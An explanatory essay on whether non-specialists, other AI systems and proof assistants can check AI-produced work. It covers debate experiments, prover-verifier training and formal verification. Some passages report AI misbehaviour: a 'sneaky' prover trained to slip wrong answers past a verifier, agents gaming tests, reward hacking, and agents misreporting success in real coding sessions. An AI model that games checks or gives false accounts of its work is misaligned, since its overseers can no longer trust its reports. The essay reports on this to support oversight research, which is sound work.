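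Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed groups therefore had about 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). In the data to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%. It arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

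Employment also varied with how people used AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to distinguish occupations where people mostly hand tasks to the AI from those where they mostly work with it. Where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment among the youngest workers was about 10% lower. Working with AI had no clear relationship with young workers' employment and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40.

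One explanation they suggest is that AI is automating "the checkable, process-intensive tasks that historically justified entry-level headcount". If so, the young workers' jobs are more like the accounting clerks' than the inventory clerks', because the simpler work is disappearing and the rest needs experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find some support for this. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and older workers' employment grew faster where people learn mainly through practice. Only the pattern among older workers remains after allowing for education.

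The evidence on pay is mixed. Accounting clerks' wages rose as their numbers fell, but base pay in exposed occupations has hardly diverged from pay elsewhere. Wages may be slow to adjust, or removing simple tasks may raise wages about as much as removing expert tasks lowers them. The records also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid jobs.

### How much of the decline is due to AI?

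Critics have proposed several other causes. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet pointed to the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in February 2026, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, that rates affect overall employment but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately. In the August version, adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates reduces the difference between the most and least exposed groups only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. But their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work.

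Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler argue that remote work explains much of the pattern, perhaps because new staff are harder to train at a distance. With their own measure of remote work, the difference in the payroll data falls only to about 15 points. The two teams use different sources, which may be why they disagree.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the difference to about 9 points. Also allowing for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. It is unclear from the data whether graduates suffered from something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or whether AI mainly replaces what people learn in formal education, in which case allowing for education also removes part of AI's effect.

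Morgan Frank and colleagues found that jobs exposed to AI were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. The payroll data partly support this. Young workers in exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining 13 points on their less exposed peers by mid-2020, but they have since lost about 30. A return to normal explains about 13 points of that loss but not the other 17, and the decline has continued for over three years since the earlier gain was erased.

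The firms in the payroll data may not be typical either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points there but only 2.2 points in a large national survey, where it could have been due to chance. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and disagree mostly about education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain part of the disagreement. In a summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices.

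*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant increase in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, compared with earlier summers or with older graduates and young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but still showed no increase. This is good evidence against a general crisis for graduates. It doesn't rule out the payroll result, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop counts as employed.

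The drop in hiring at the firms in the payroll data therefore looks real, but its cause and its size in the wider economy remain uncertain. If AI is the cause, fewer people may gain the experience to check AI's output, as Catalini and colleagues predict.

### Who reviews what AI produces

Payroll records do not show how people spend their day. The direct evidence on review comes mostly from software development. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied open-source projects after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. Output rose, mainly because less experienced contributors wrote more. Their code needed more rework, which the experienced core developers took on. These developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own.

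A small percentage increase in review came with a large drop in the code that core developers wrote. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which time spent on one duty is taken from another. However, the projects depended partly on volunteers, and core developers can lose interest in writing code for reasons unrelated to review. The tool also did far less than current AI agents. Still, the study shows how a tool can let less skilled people produce work that specialists must still check, whereas an employer short of specialists needs less skilled people to be able to do the checking.

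Review may take less time than this suggests. In a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers in early 2025, METR found from screen recordings that when the developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They took 19% longer to finish their tasks than they did without AI, so review accounted for only part of the delay. The tools they used are now well out of date. Better AI makes fewer mistakes per line but produces many more lines, and the trial cannot show which effect is larger today.

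The most recent figure comes from Google DeepMind. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Steering includes telling the AI what to do, so the figure covers specifying work as well as checking it. It also counts a one-sentence correction the same as an afternoon of an engineer's work. The other 12% may still have been checked, since a person can approve a change without contributing to it. A firm that wanted to know whether it could manage with fewer specialists would need to record how many hours each change took and whether a less experienced colleague could have done the same review.

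## Experiments on checking by non-specialists and by AI

Researchers can test directly whether a less experienced person could do a specialist's review. They give people questions too hard for them to answer alone, vary how the answers are presented, and count how often people judge the answers correctly. Much of this work comes from AI safety researchers, who want people to be able to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

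### Judges who have not read the story

Such an experiment needs questions that the judge can't answer but the researchers can. One way to create them is to hide a text from the judge. The researchers choose a short story and a hard question about it, with one right answer and one wrong one. The people or AI systems that argue for an answer can read the story, but the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. Because the story is fiction, general knowledge doesn't help the judge.

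*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used this design with science fiction stories. Its 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, acted as both debaters and judges. In a debate, two people who had read the story each defended one answer, and the software marked their quotations as genuine. In the comparison condition, a single adviser defended one answer, which was wrong half the time. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

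Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of sessions with a single adviser. Guessing would have given 50%, and the researchers estimated that the highest achievable score was about 92.5% because some questions were ambiguous. Advisers who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of their mistakes with a single adviser, judges had failed to draw out a key piece of evidence that the adviser was hiding. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and has a strong reason to present that evidence.

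The researchers also ranked judges by a score that rewarded honest estimates of probability:

log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

where p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge prolonged the session. A judge who said "50%" and stopped at once would score −1. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 with one adviser. By this measure, the average judge would have done better to ignore the adviser altogether, because confident mistakes and long sessions cost so many points.

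The benefit of debate disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after hearing one adviser. GPT-4 quoted less from the story than people did, often repeated itself, and was bad at defending wrong answers.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported much larger gains from AI debate. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments and a second model picked the most persuasive. Human judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. This rose to 78% with one AI adviser and 88% with a debate. Judges who read a finished transcript did as well as those who could ask questions during the debate, so a firm could prepare such debates in advance. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while a more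 persuasive lone adviser made them less accurate.

These are large gains, but the judges in both experiments lacked information rather than training. Anyone who could follow the debate could also have read the story, probably in about half an hour. Someone who has never studied structural engineering can't catch up with an engineer that way. The software also did part of the checking by confirming that quotations were real. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this check, a debater could invent a different story to support the wrong answer, and the judge could not tell.

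### Debates about the real world

Later experiments used real facts, about which judges may already have firm and mistaken opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These participants judged whether claims were true, with GPT-4o supplying arguments and references. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged. When judges started with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one, they kept the right answer in only 49% of sessions. Debate had a clear advantage over a single adviser among people with mainstream views, but among sceptics the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

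*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used questions closer to specialist work. They covered ten scientific and technical developments that few people know about, such as mirror life, a proposed form of life built from mirror-image molecules. Each of the 507 participants judged one question. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and they had no hidden text to quote. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

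The improvement is statistically significant, but it started from a low level because the researchers deliberately included many people with a false belief about the topic. Debate corrected some of these false beliefs, but the judges still did little better than chance. The percentages imply that the debate group had about 90 judges, and a group of that size guessing at random would score at least 57.6% about 9% of the time.

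| Experiment | Who argued | Before or without help | After one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People, with a hidden story | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4, with a hidden story | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, with a hidden story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o, with references | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
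| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, with no shared text | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

Final accuracy was lower where judges had less verified evidence. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this is why, but the pattern fits Khan and colleagues' warning about invented stories. Carro and colleagues also point to earlier work in which debate did not reliably beat a judge answering the question without one, unless the debaters had information the judge lacked.

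Combining several judges helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and gave more weight to the confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Judges who were at least 85% sure were right three-quarters of the time. A firm could accept those judgements and send the rest to a specialist, but in this experiment that would have meant sending 72% of them.

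### Explanations that a reader can check

An AI system's explanation of its answer often fails to help people check that answer, although reading one is simpler than judging a debate, which requires weighing two cases. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) tries to work out why. It compares 29 experiments in which a person made the final decision after seeing AI advice and an explanation, to find out when the person and the AI together did better than either would alone.

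Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps if it lets the user verify the AI's answer, and that showing how the AI reached the answer is not enough. In 24 of the experiments, the explanation did not allow such a check. In 21 of these, the person and the AI together failed to beat the better of the two working alone. In the other three they succeeded, but people did equally well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In all five experiments with checkable explanations, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pattern is striking, but five is a small number, and Fok and Weld already had access to the published results when they decided which explanations were checkable.

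One of the five asked people whether a maze had a route from entrance to exit. If the AI says yes and draws the route, anyone can trace it in seconds. If the route runs through a wall, the user learns that this route is wrong but not whether another exists. Fok and Weld then imagine a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit is nearest. A route to one exit is not enough to check the answer. They expect that showing the shortest route to each exit would help, but the user would still have to trust that each route was the shortest.

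Highlighting a sentence that supports an answer can help people check the answer in one task and mislead them in another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Albert Einstein was born. But an AI system asked whether a film review is favourable might answer yes and highlight a sentence that praises the special effects, although the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The sentence really is in the review and seems to support the answer, so highlighting it makes the mistake more convincing.

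Fok and Weld also give an example in which perfect checking does not make up for a lack of skill at the task. Avery can classify 80% of images correctly and Blake 50%. The AI is right only 10% of the time, but both can tell perfectly when it is right, and otherwise do the task themselves. Avery then reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, and Blake 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. Blake can reject the AI's wrong answers, but he has to replace them with his own, which are right only half the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the same calculation would give 98% for Avery and 95% for Blake. So where answers are checkable, better AI reduces the advantage of having a skilled person do the checking.

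### Training AI to write checkable solutions

If checkable answers are so useful, developers could train AI to produce them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with primary-school maths problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged them. Training alternated between two steps:

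1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practised two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. In the "sneaky" role, it earned them for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted.

A trick that fooled the verifier in one round was used for training in the next, so later mistakes were harder to spot. In one later example, the prover had to work out how many gallons of paint would cover 1,150 square feet if each gallon covered 400. It wrote that 1,150 ÷ 400 is 3.25, rounded up to four gallons, and made no other mistakes. The correct figure is 2.875, which rounds up to three.

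The researchers then gave human checkers 45 seconds to judge each solution. They also trained a version of the prover only to get the right answer. That version became the most accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. People made nearly twice as many errors checking them as they had made checking solutions from before the training, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). With prover-verifier training, people judged the helpful solutions as accurately as the original ones, but the prover's accuracy rose only about half as much as it did when trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

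The legibility tax may be avoidable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes training one model to solve a problem and another to translate the solution into a form that is easy to check. The paper leaves tests with human checkers to future work.

This result is encouraging, because solutions written for a small AI model might not have suited people. However, every checker presumably knew enough arithmetic and lacked only time. The experiment therefore shows that training can reduce the time a check takes, but not the specialist knowledge it requires. The method also needs problems with known answers, which in a specialist field a specialist would have to supply first.

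### Can another AI do the review?

A firm might prefer to have an AI system, rather than people, review another AI system's work. How well this works depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose the first system gets 10 items in 100 wrong. If the reviewer misses one error in ten, one wrong item gets through. If it makes the same mistake as the first system on six of those ten items, at least six get through, however well it checks the rest.

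Catalini and colleagues assumed that AI checkers would share the producer's blind spots, and the measurements so far partly support this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models agreed more if they shared a developer or basic design. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their developers and designs differed. A second model may therefore be less likely to catch the mistakes that better models still make.

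*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they rise and fall together exactly. Among human forecasters, it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If three forecasters are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts multiplies the typical squared error by

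(1 + 2r) ÷ 3

where r is the correlation. At 0.77, this reduces the squared error by 15%. At 0.2, a typical figure for people, it falls by 53%. Consulting three models is therefore worth much less than it appears.

The human figure comes from other studies with different questions, so the comparison is rough. Forecasting also differs from checking, because a surprising event makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction, while a reviewer may find the evidence it needs in the finished work. The overlap in an ordinary review could therefore be smaller than these figures suggest, particularly if the reviewer can run tests or look up sources.

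Mixing models may help panels of AI judges. Carro and colleagues set up such panels and instructed some judges to start from a false belief. In panels of three copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. With different models and personas, these figures were reversed. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58% to 64%, but did not help panels of identical models. Adding more copies of the same judge did not help either.

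Debate had helped human judges but did little for most AI judges. Without any planted belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. Both were still far more accurate than the human judges on these topics, so a firm that only wanted the right answer would have done better to ask either model than to show a person the debate.

### Dividing the checks between people and AI

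A firm can use both human and AI checkers and give each the items it is better at judging. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. Checkers had to decide whether each sentence was factually accurate. The human checkers were online workers who had not been selected for skill in fact-checking.

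The AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of attempts that gave the most common verdict. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Having people judge just those sentences raised the overall accuracy to 89.3%.

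The researchers then tried ten ways for the AI to help people with the difficult sentences. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence. They did better when they saw only the search results and quotations it had found. Overall accuracy then reached 91.3%, which implies that people now judged about 85% of the difficult sentences correctly. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, because a checker can verify a quotation from a source instead of having to trust the AI's verdict.

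As people got better at the task with practice, the quotations stopped helping, and the kinds of help that pushed them towards a verdict made them do worse. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the benefit would probably be smaller on new ones. Even so, dividing the work this way used untrained people for only 15% of the items and did better than either group alone.

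Similarly, OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found many more flaws in summaries when a model pointed out possible ones. Christiano expected laypeople to do well when told where to look, as they were here. Later results were less favourable. Jain and colleagues note that a more recent OpenAI critic found more errors than individual people did, but that people working with it did no better than the critic alone. Adding a person may only add mistakes if the AI is better than the person at every part of a check.

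### When an agent passes the check without doing the task

In the experiments described so far, the producer made honest mistakes or argued for an answer the researchers assigned to it. AI agents sometimes satisfy the literal terms of a check without doing the task, an example of Goodhart's law. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes one form, in which an agent solves a test by using information the test's designers did not intend it to have. The score then doesn't measure whether the agent can do the work.

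*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. At that rate, a firm that runs 1,000 sessions a month would get about 20 false reports, each of which could mislead someone who reads only the agent's summary.

Counts of cheating can miss cases. NIST (2025) had people confirm each instance of cheating that its tool flagged, but warned that the tool might overlook others. It also urged other evaluators to examine the records of what agents did, not only their scores. That makes cheating easier to find, but someone has to know what a legitimate solution would have looked like.

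*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied training in which an AI judge scores a model's attempts. Adding a critic that pointed out flaws to the judge made the model less likely to earn high scores for bad work. The paper contrasts this with another recent experiment, in which debate training improved accuracy but made this problem worse. It is too early to say which result is typical.

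### How far this resembles paid work

Most of these experiments used short questions with a single correct answer, which the researchers already knew. Judges usually chose between two options. In an office, the checker typically has to decide whether to accept a single report, with no rival version to compare it with. The report's worst fault may be an omission, and neither a highlighted quotation nor a clear argument will draw attention to that.

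Errors are also usually less common at work. In many of the experiments, the adviser was wrong half the time. Suppose instead that 50 reports in 1,000 are wrong, and that a non-specialist judges right and wrong reports equally well. These are the results at the accuracy of Khan and colleagues' judges and at that of Carro and colleagues':

| | 88% accuracy | 57.6% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reports caught | 44 | 29 |
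| Wrong reports accepted | 6 | 21 |
| Good reports rejected | 114 | 403 |
| Reports left for a specialist | 158 | 432 |

At 88% accuracy, the firm could have a specialist review only the 158 rejected reports, and fewer than 1% of the accepted ones would be wrong. That could save a great deal of specialist time. At 57.6%, the specialist would still have to review 432 reports, and 3.7% of the accepted ones would be wrong, compared with 5% without any checking, so the checks would hardly be worth running. A firm would need to know which case its work resembled, and the hidden-story experiments can't show that for work that takes training to understand.

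The fact-checking experiment most closely resembles a real job, because the sentences came from answers to actual users and most of them were probably easy. Even the best arrangement misjudged about 9 sentences in 100. Jain and colleagues could count those mistakes only because more reliable human raters had already checked every sentence.

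## Machine-checked mathematics and software

In mathematics and some kinds of software, the producer can supply a proof, and a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq checks every step. The checker then does not need trusted answers of the kind that Jain and colleagues relied on.

### Definitions, a statement and a proof

Suppose a student wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. She first defines a number n as even if n = 2k for some whole number k. She then states that if a and b are even, so is a + b. In the proof, she writes a as 2j and b as 2k and adds them to get 2(j + k), which is twice a whole number. A small program called the kernel compares each step with the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

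The kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it or how they found it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs an excellent job for AI, because the checker will reject any nonsense and the AI can try again.

But if the student forgets to say that k must be a whole number, every number counts as even, including 3, because 3 = 2 × 1.5. The kernel still accepts the proof, although the theorem is no longer about even numbers. So somebody has to read the statement and every definition it depends on.

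People checking a proof also have to look at its axioms, which are claims that the kernel accepts without proof. A dishonest author could declare the theorem itself to be an axiom. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and most mathematics needs only three standard ones, so this check is quick. Software proofs usually rest on further assumptions about the machine. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed proofs about SP1, a system that lets one computer show another that it ran a program correctly. SP1's developers had assumed without proof that the system's memory behaved consistently and that certain lookup tables were correct.

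Proof assistants can have faults. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes how the security firm exploited a disagreement between two ways Lean can run a calculation. One method returned the result that a piece of text was empty and the other that it wasn't, and anyone can prove anything from a contradiction. The Lean team fixed the most serious part within about three hours and the rest within five days. The usual protection is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different people.

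### What a sorting program has to do

For software, the statement to be checked is that a program meets its specification. Suppose the specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers is "the output is in order". A program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The specification also has to say that the output contains the same items as the input, and even that wording could allow a program to drop duplicates.

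| The specification requires that the output | Given 3, 1, 3, a program could return |
|---|---|
| is in order | an empty list |
| is in order and has the same values as the input | 1, 3 |
| is in order and has each value as many times as the input | 1, 3, 3 |

A proof assistant would accept a correct proof that any of the three programs meets its specification. Most adults can see what is wrong with the first two, but only after somebody has thought of the empty list and the repeated number. Even the third specification leaves out speed, so a program could meet it and still be too slow to use.

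AI systems make the same kind of mistake. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that should pick the shortest list from a collection. The AI's specification required the result to be as short as the shortest list but did not require it to come from the collection. Given [1, 2] and [3], the program could return [9] and still meet the specification.

### From seL4 to 123 libraries

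For a long time, the work needed to write a proof mattered more than the quality of the specification. The standard example is seL4, an operating system core with 8,700 lines of C code, for which researchers completed a proof in 2009. According to Kleppmann, the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about half a working day and 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Few firms used formal verification because it took so much work.

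In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of unusual inputs to detect crashes. The researchers turned each test into a claim about all inputs, and Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq to check.

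The proofs cover 239 of these test programs. Each proof shows that the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 MB. The guarantee applies to a single-threaded program (one that does one thing at a time) with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V chip. It doesn't cover faults in real hardware or parts of a library that the test never reaches. It also doesn't generally rule out wrong answers. A library for opening compressed files could return the wrong file every time and still satisfy the guarantee, unless the test checked the contents.

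Claude first had to patch bugs in some of the libraries, so those proofs apply to the patched versions. It found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) concludes that proofs are no longer too expensive for most real-world projects.

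That is a fair conclusion about proofs, but the comparison with seL4 makes the newer work look stronger than it is. The seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires, while the library proofs mostly show that programs don't crash. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains that people use "formally verified" for many different things, and these two are a good example. AI has made long proofs easy to write, and the new ones are no shorter. They total about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction.

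The researchers could work at this scale partly because they needed little new specification. "It never crashes" means the same for every library, and the libraries' own programmers had already written the tests. Requirements specific to one program take more work to specify. The project also produced an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it matched a formal account of how Python behaves. To check that account, the researchers ran 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the differences, in about 850 programs, all came from edge cases that were already known.

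Google DeepMind has proved more demanding properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including forward secrecy, which means that a thief who steals today's keys can't use them to read yesterday's messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.5 million lines of proof that rest on about 26,000 lines of specification and chip model. People have to trust those 26,000 lines, but only the kernel has to check the proof. That is one line for every 250 lines of proof, but a reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would still need 130 hours and would have to understand both cryptography and machine code.

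### The Riemann hypothesis

The best case for machine checking is a proof that no person could read. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose behaviour is closely connected with how prime numbers are spread out. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros lie on one particular vertical line in the complex plane. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, consisting of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean.

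A day later the maintainers of Lean and of Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, declared that they had full confidence in it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the files without errors and obtained the same raw proof.
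3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly the one stated in Mathlib.
4. Several checkers, by different people and in different programming languages, had accepted the raw proof.

Only the first of these takes knowledge of number theory. Anyone who can run the programs on a suitable computer can do the others. Sutherland ran one of the independent checkers at MIT, and it finished in under 28 minutes (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in Alpöge's files could not have interfered with them.

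The first reason is strong here because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have shaped it to suit one. They also used the same definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a well-known result about primes. A mistaken definition would probably have got in the way, so the proof is some evidence that the definitions mean what mathematicians intend.

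Alpöge's release also proved a more general hypothesis about a family of related functions, for which it supplied its own statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts a little over twenty lines in total that a person still has to read, and shows what happens if someone changes them. Two of the lines about the related functions cover only zeros whose real part (horizontal position in the plane) is greater than 0. If "greater than" became "at least" in either line, the statement would include genuine zeros that are not where the hypothesis puts them, and would be false.

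That kind of slip is fairly safe, since nobody can prove a false statement. A slip that leaves the statement true but trivial is more dangerous. If the statement covered only zeros with a real part greater than 1, the proof would be easy and worthless, because mathematicians have long known that there are no such zeros. The kernel would still accept it, just as it would accept a proof of the intended statement.

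On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that its theorem statements are identical to the originals, so no specialist had to read them again. He checked it with six kernels, and all accepted it after five hours.

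Someone can know that the hypothesis is true without knowing why. Rubinstein has also been writing an explanation for human readers, with AI help. Two days after the release, it was 265 pages long and still relied on the Lean files for thirteen steps it did not prove. People who want to use the ideas elsewhere will need that explanation, and it will take number theorists to understand it.

Specialists can also overlook gaps in proofs that only they can read. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills about 15,000 pages. Mathematicians announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but the part on quasithin groups was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap only in 2004. A proof assistant's kernel would have rejected the proof until somebody supplied the missing part.

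### Twenty-two million questions

The Equational Theories Project tested whether a proof assistant would let mathematicians accept work from people they didn't know. The mathematician Terence Tao started it in September 2024. It concerned simple laws that an operation ◇ might obey, such as the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, and the associative law, (x ◇ y) ◇ z = x ◇ (y ◇ z). The project covered all 4,694 laws that use the operation up to four times. The aim was to determine, for each ordered pair of different laws, whether the first implies the second. There are 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 such pairs.

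Many of the answers are easy to check. To see that the associative law does not imply the commutative law, let x ◇ y always equal x. Both sides of the associative law then equal x, so it holds. But a ◇ b is a and b ◇ a is b, so the commutative law fails whenever a and b differ. Lean can check this argument, as can anyone able to follow a rule.

Contributors submitted their proofs to a shared online repository, where Lean checked them automatically. The organisers did not have to know who a contributor was or redo the algebra, but they did have to keep the files organised and decide what to work on next. A program had generated the list of laws, so there was very little room to argue about what a question meant, and contributors could not earn credit by answering an easier one.

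Professional mathematicians worked alongside programmers and amateurs. Participants without research training in algebra mostly wrote programs to search for small counterexamples, ran existing proof-finding software, and built web pages showing which questions were still open. These methods settled the great majority of the questions within weeks. The few that remained took months and new mathematical ideas, largely from people with much more training. Lean's timeline gives December 2025 as the completion date.

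Lean removed the need for a specialist to check each contribution, but some people still could not contribute to the hardest parts. The project also chose a subject in which a computer could write the specifications, which is rare outside mathematics.

### Where verified software still fails

The main objection to formal verification is that software mostly fails because the specification is wrong or missing, and a proof can't help with that. Some evidence comes from a Lean version of zlib, a widely used program for compressing files. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved that compressing and then decompressing any file under a gigabyte returns the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, so the project needed other theorems about the compressed format. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a researcher had Claude attack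 the program with 105 million test runs. Claude found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found a crash in the archive reader, which had no specification, and a serious flaw in the underlying Lean software that every such program relies on.

According to *MutDafny* (2025), Fonseca and colleagues found 16 faults in three verified distributed systems. They traced the faults to assumptions behind the proofs, many of which were about how the proved code connected to everything else.

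These cases show where faults remain after a proof, but not what causes most failures in ordinary software, because the proof has already removed the errors from the part of the program it covers. Crashes and memory errors are still common in unverified software, and the library proofs rule out exactly those. The objection is stronger for logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule about how it should behave. For example, a shop's website might accept the same discount code twice without crashing, because its code allows it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such rules as implicit and notes that automated tools rarely detect violations.

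Written specifications can also be wrong. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (2026) examined how open-source projects use bounded model checking, a less demanding method that checks every behaviour of a program up to a set limit. It found specification errors in 35 of the small programs that set up these checks, across ten projects.

AI-written specifications seem to be considerably worse. Wang and colleagues collected 13,716 AI attempts to write a program, its specification and a proof. Of those that the verification software accepted, only 42.3% passed three further checks without a warning. One check looked for specifications that ruled nothing out, another tested them on examples, and the last compared them with a reference specification. The comparison raises a warning whenever the software can't prove that two specifications are equivalent, even if they are, so the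 share of good specifications is probably higher than 42.3%. The systems whose work the verifier accepted most often did not consistently write better specifications, so acceptance rates can be a misleading way to judge such tools.

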